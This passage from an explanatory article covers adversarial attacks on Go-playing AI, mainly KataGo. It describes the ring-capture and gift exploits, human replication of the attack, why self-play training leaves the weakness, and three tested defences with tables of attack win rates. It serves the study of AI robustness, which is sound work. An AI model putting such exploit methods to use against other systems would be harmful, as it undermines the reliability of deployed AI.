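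The adversary is otherwise a poor player. In a game analysed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent by the ninth move. Amateurs beat the adversary because they can easily see the danger and capture the inner group in time. Training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo, and so did not favour moves that work against anyone else.

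People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. According to *Human games*, another page of the website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Other players have used the attack against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

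The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. These programs share the weakness, but an attacker has to adapt somewhat to exploit it reliably, as Pelrine could.

### Why self-play leaves the gap

KataGo learns by playing against itself, so training corrects a misjudgement only if games reach the relevant position and turn out differently from what the network predicted. Rings are rare in ordinary play, and when one forms, both copies misjudge it in the same way. The copy that could capture the ring predicts no benefit from trying, so the mistake will often not affect the result. The language model that learned a fixed markup against copies of itself had a similar weakness, which appeared only when the researchers changed the scale of prices.

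Even a mistake that loses self-play games may lose too few of them to matter in training. Suppose that a ring decides one in 10,000 self-play games. Correcting the error would change at most 0.01 per cent of KataGo's self-play results, but an adversary that creates a ring in every game can use the same error to win almost every time.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests that its network learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. These shapes can confuse people too, but people usually learn the exception from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

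Some idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. They require a player to find an exact best response to its opponent's past play, which would include capturing the rings. KataGo's training instead improves on moves that its network already rates highly.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness.

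In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings of stones. Later versions of KataGo defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the earlier adversaries in most games, but it still often lost to the last adversary and to one trained separately.

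The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can directly affect any other. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players.

The table gives the win rates of new adversaries against each defended program. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute with that of the program it attacked.

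| Defended program | Attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds** | Ring, last adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds** | Ring, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
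| **Vision transformer** | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It could normally take a stone back, but here that move would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. So a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

The 467 per cent figure is misleadingly high because the transformer program had relatively little training and because the figure includes the computing used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the new program took about 410 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 days to train the program itself.

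The defences did make attacks harder. None of the new ring attacks matched the original 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more. The nine rounds also weakened the program, which lost 66 per cent of its games against the original KataGo.

Defending against a known attack took little compute, but the defence did not work against rings of a different size or inner shape, even though a person would handle them all the same way. Tseng and colleagues think training against many more attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

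### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Because the transformer program was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. Later evidence suggests it is not the only one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared two networks trained on records of human games. Using positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network and 24 per cent against one that also contained transformer layers.

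Both networks were vulnerable, although neither had learned by self-play. Strong human players probably create few such rings either, so training on any data in which rings are rare may leave a network with the same weakness. The 24 per cent figure could be too optimistic, because the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network.

Wu says in the interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". In summer 2026, KataGo adopted a transformer design of its own. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reported that the new network misreads complicated fights less often, but gave no results against ring attacks.

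KataGo also lost to a strong opponent that summer, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official game. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he went on to win the match two games to one.

Shin received a two-stone handicap, so that defeat is not evidence of exploitability. Even a perfect player could lose after giving an opponent a head start. By contrast, Pelrine's ring attack beat the KataGo-based program on the Go server even when the program started with nine extra stones.
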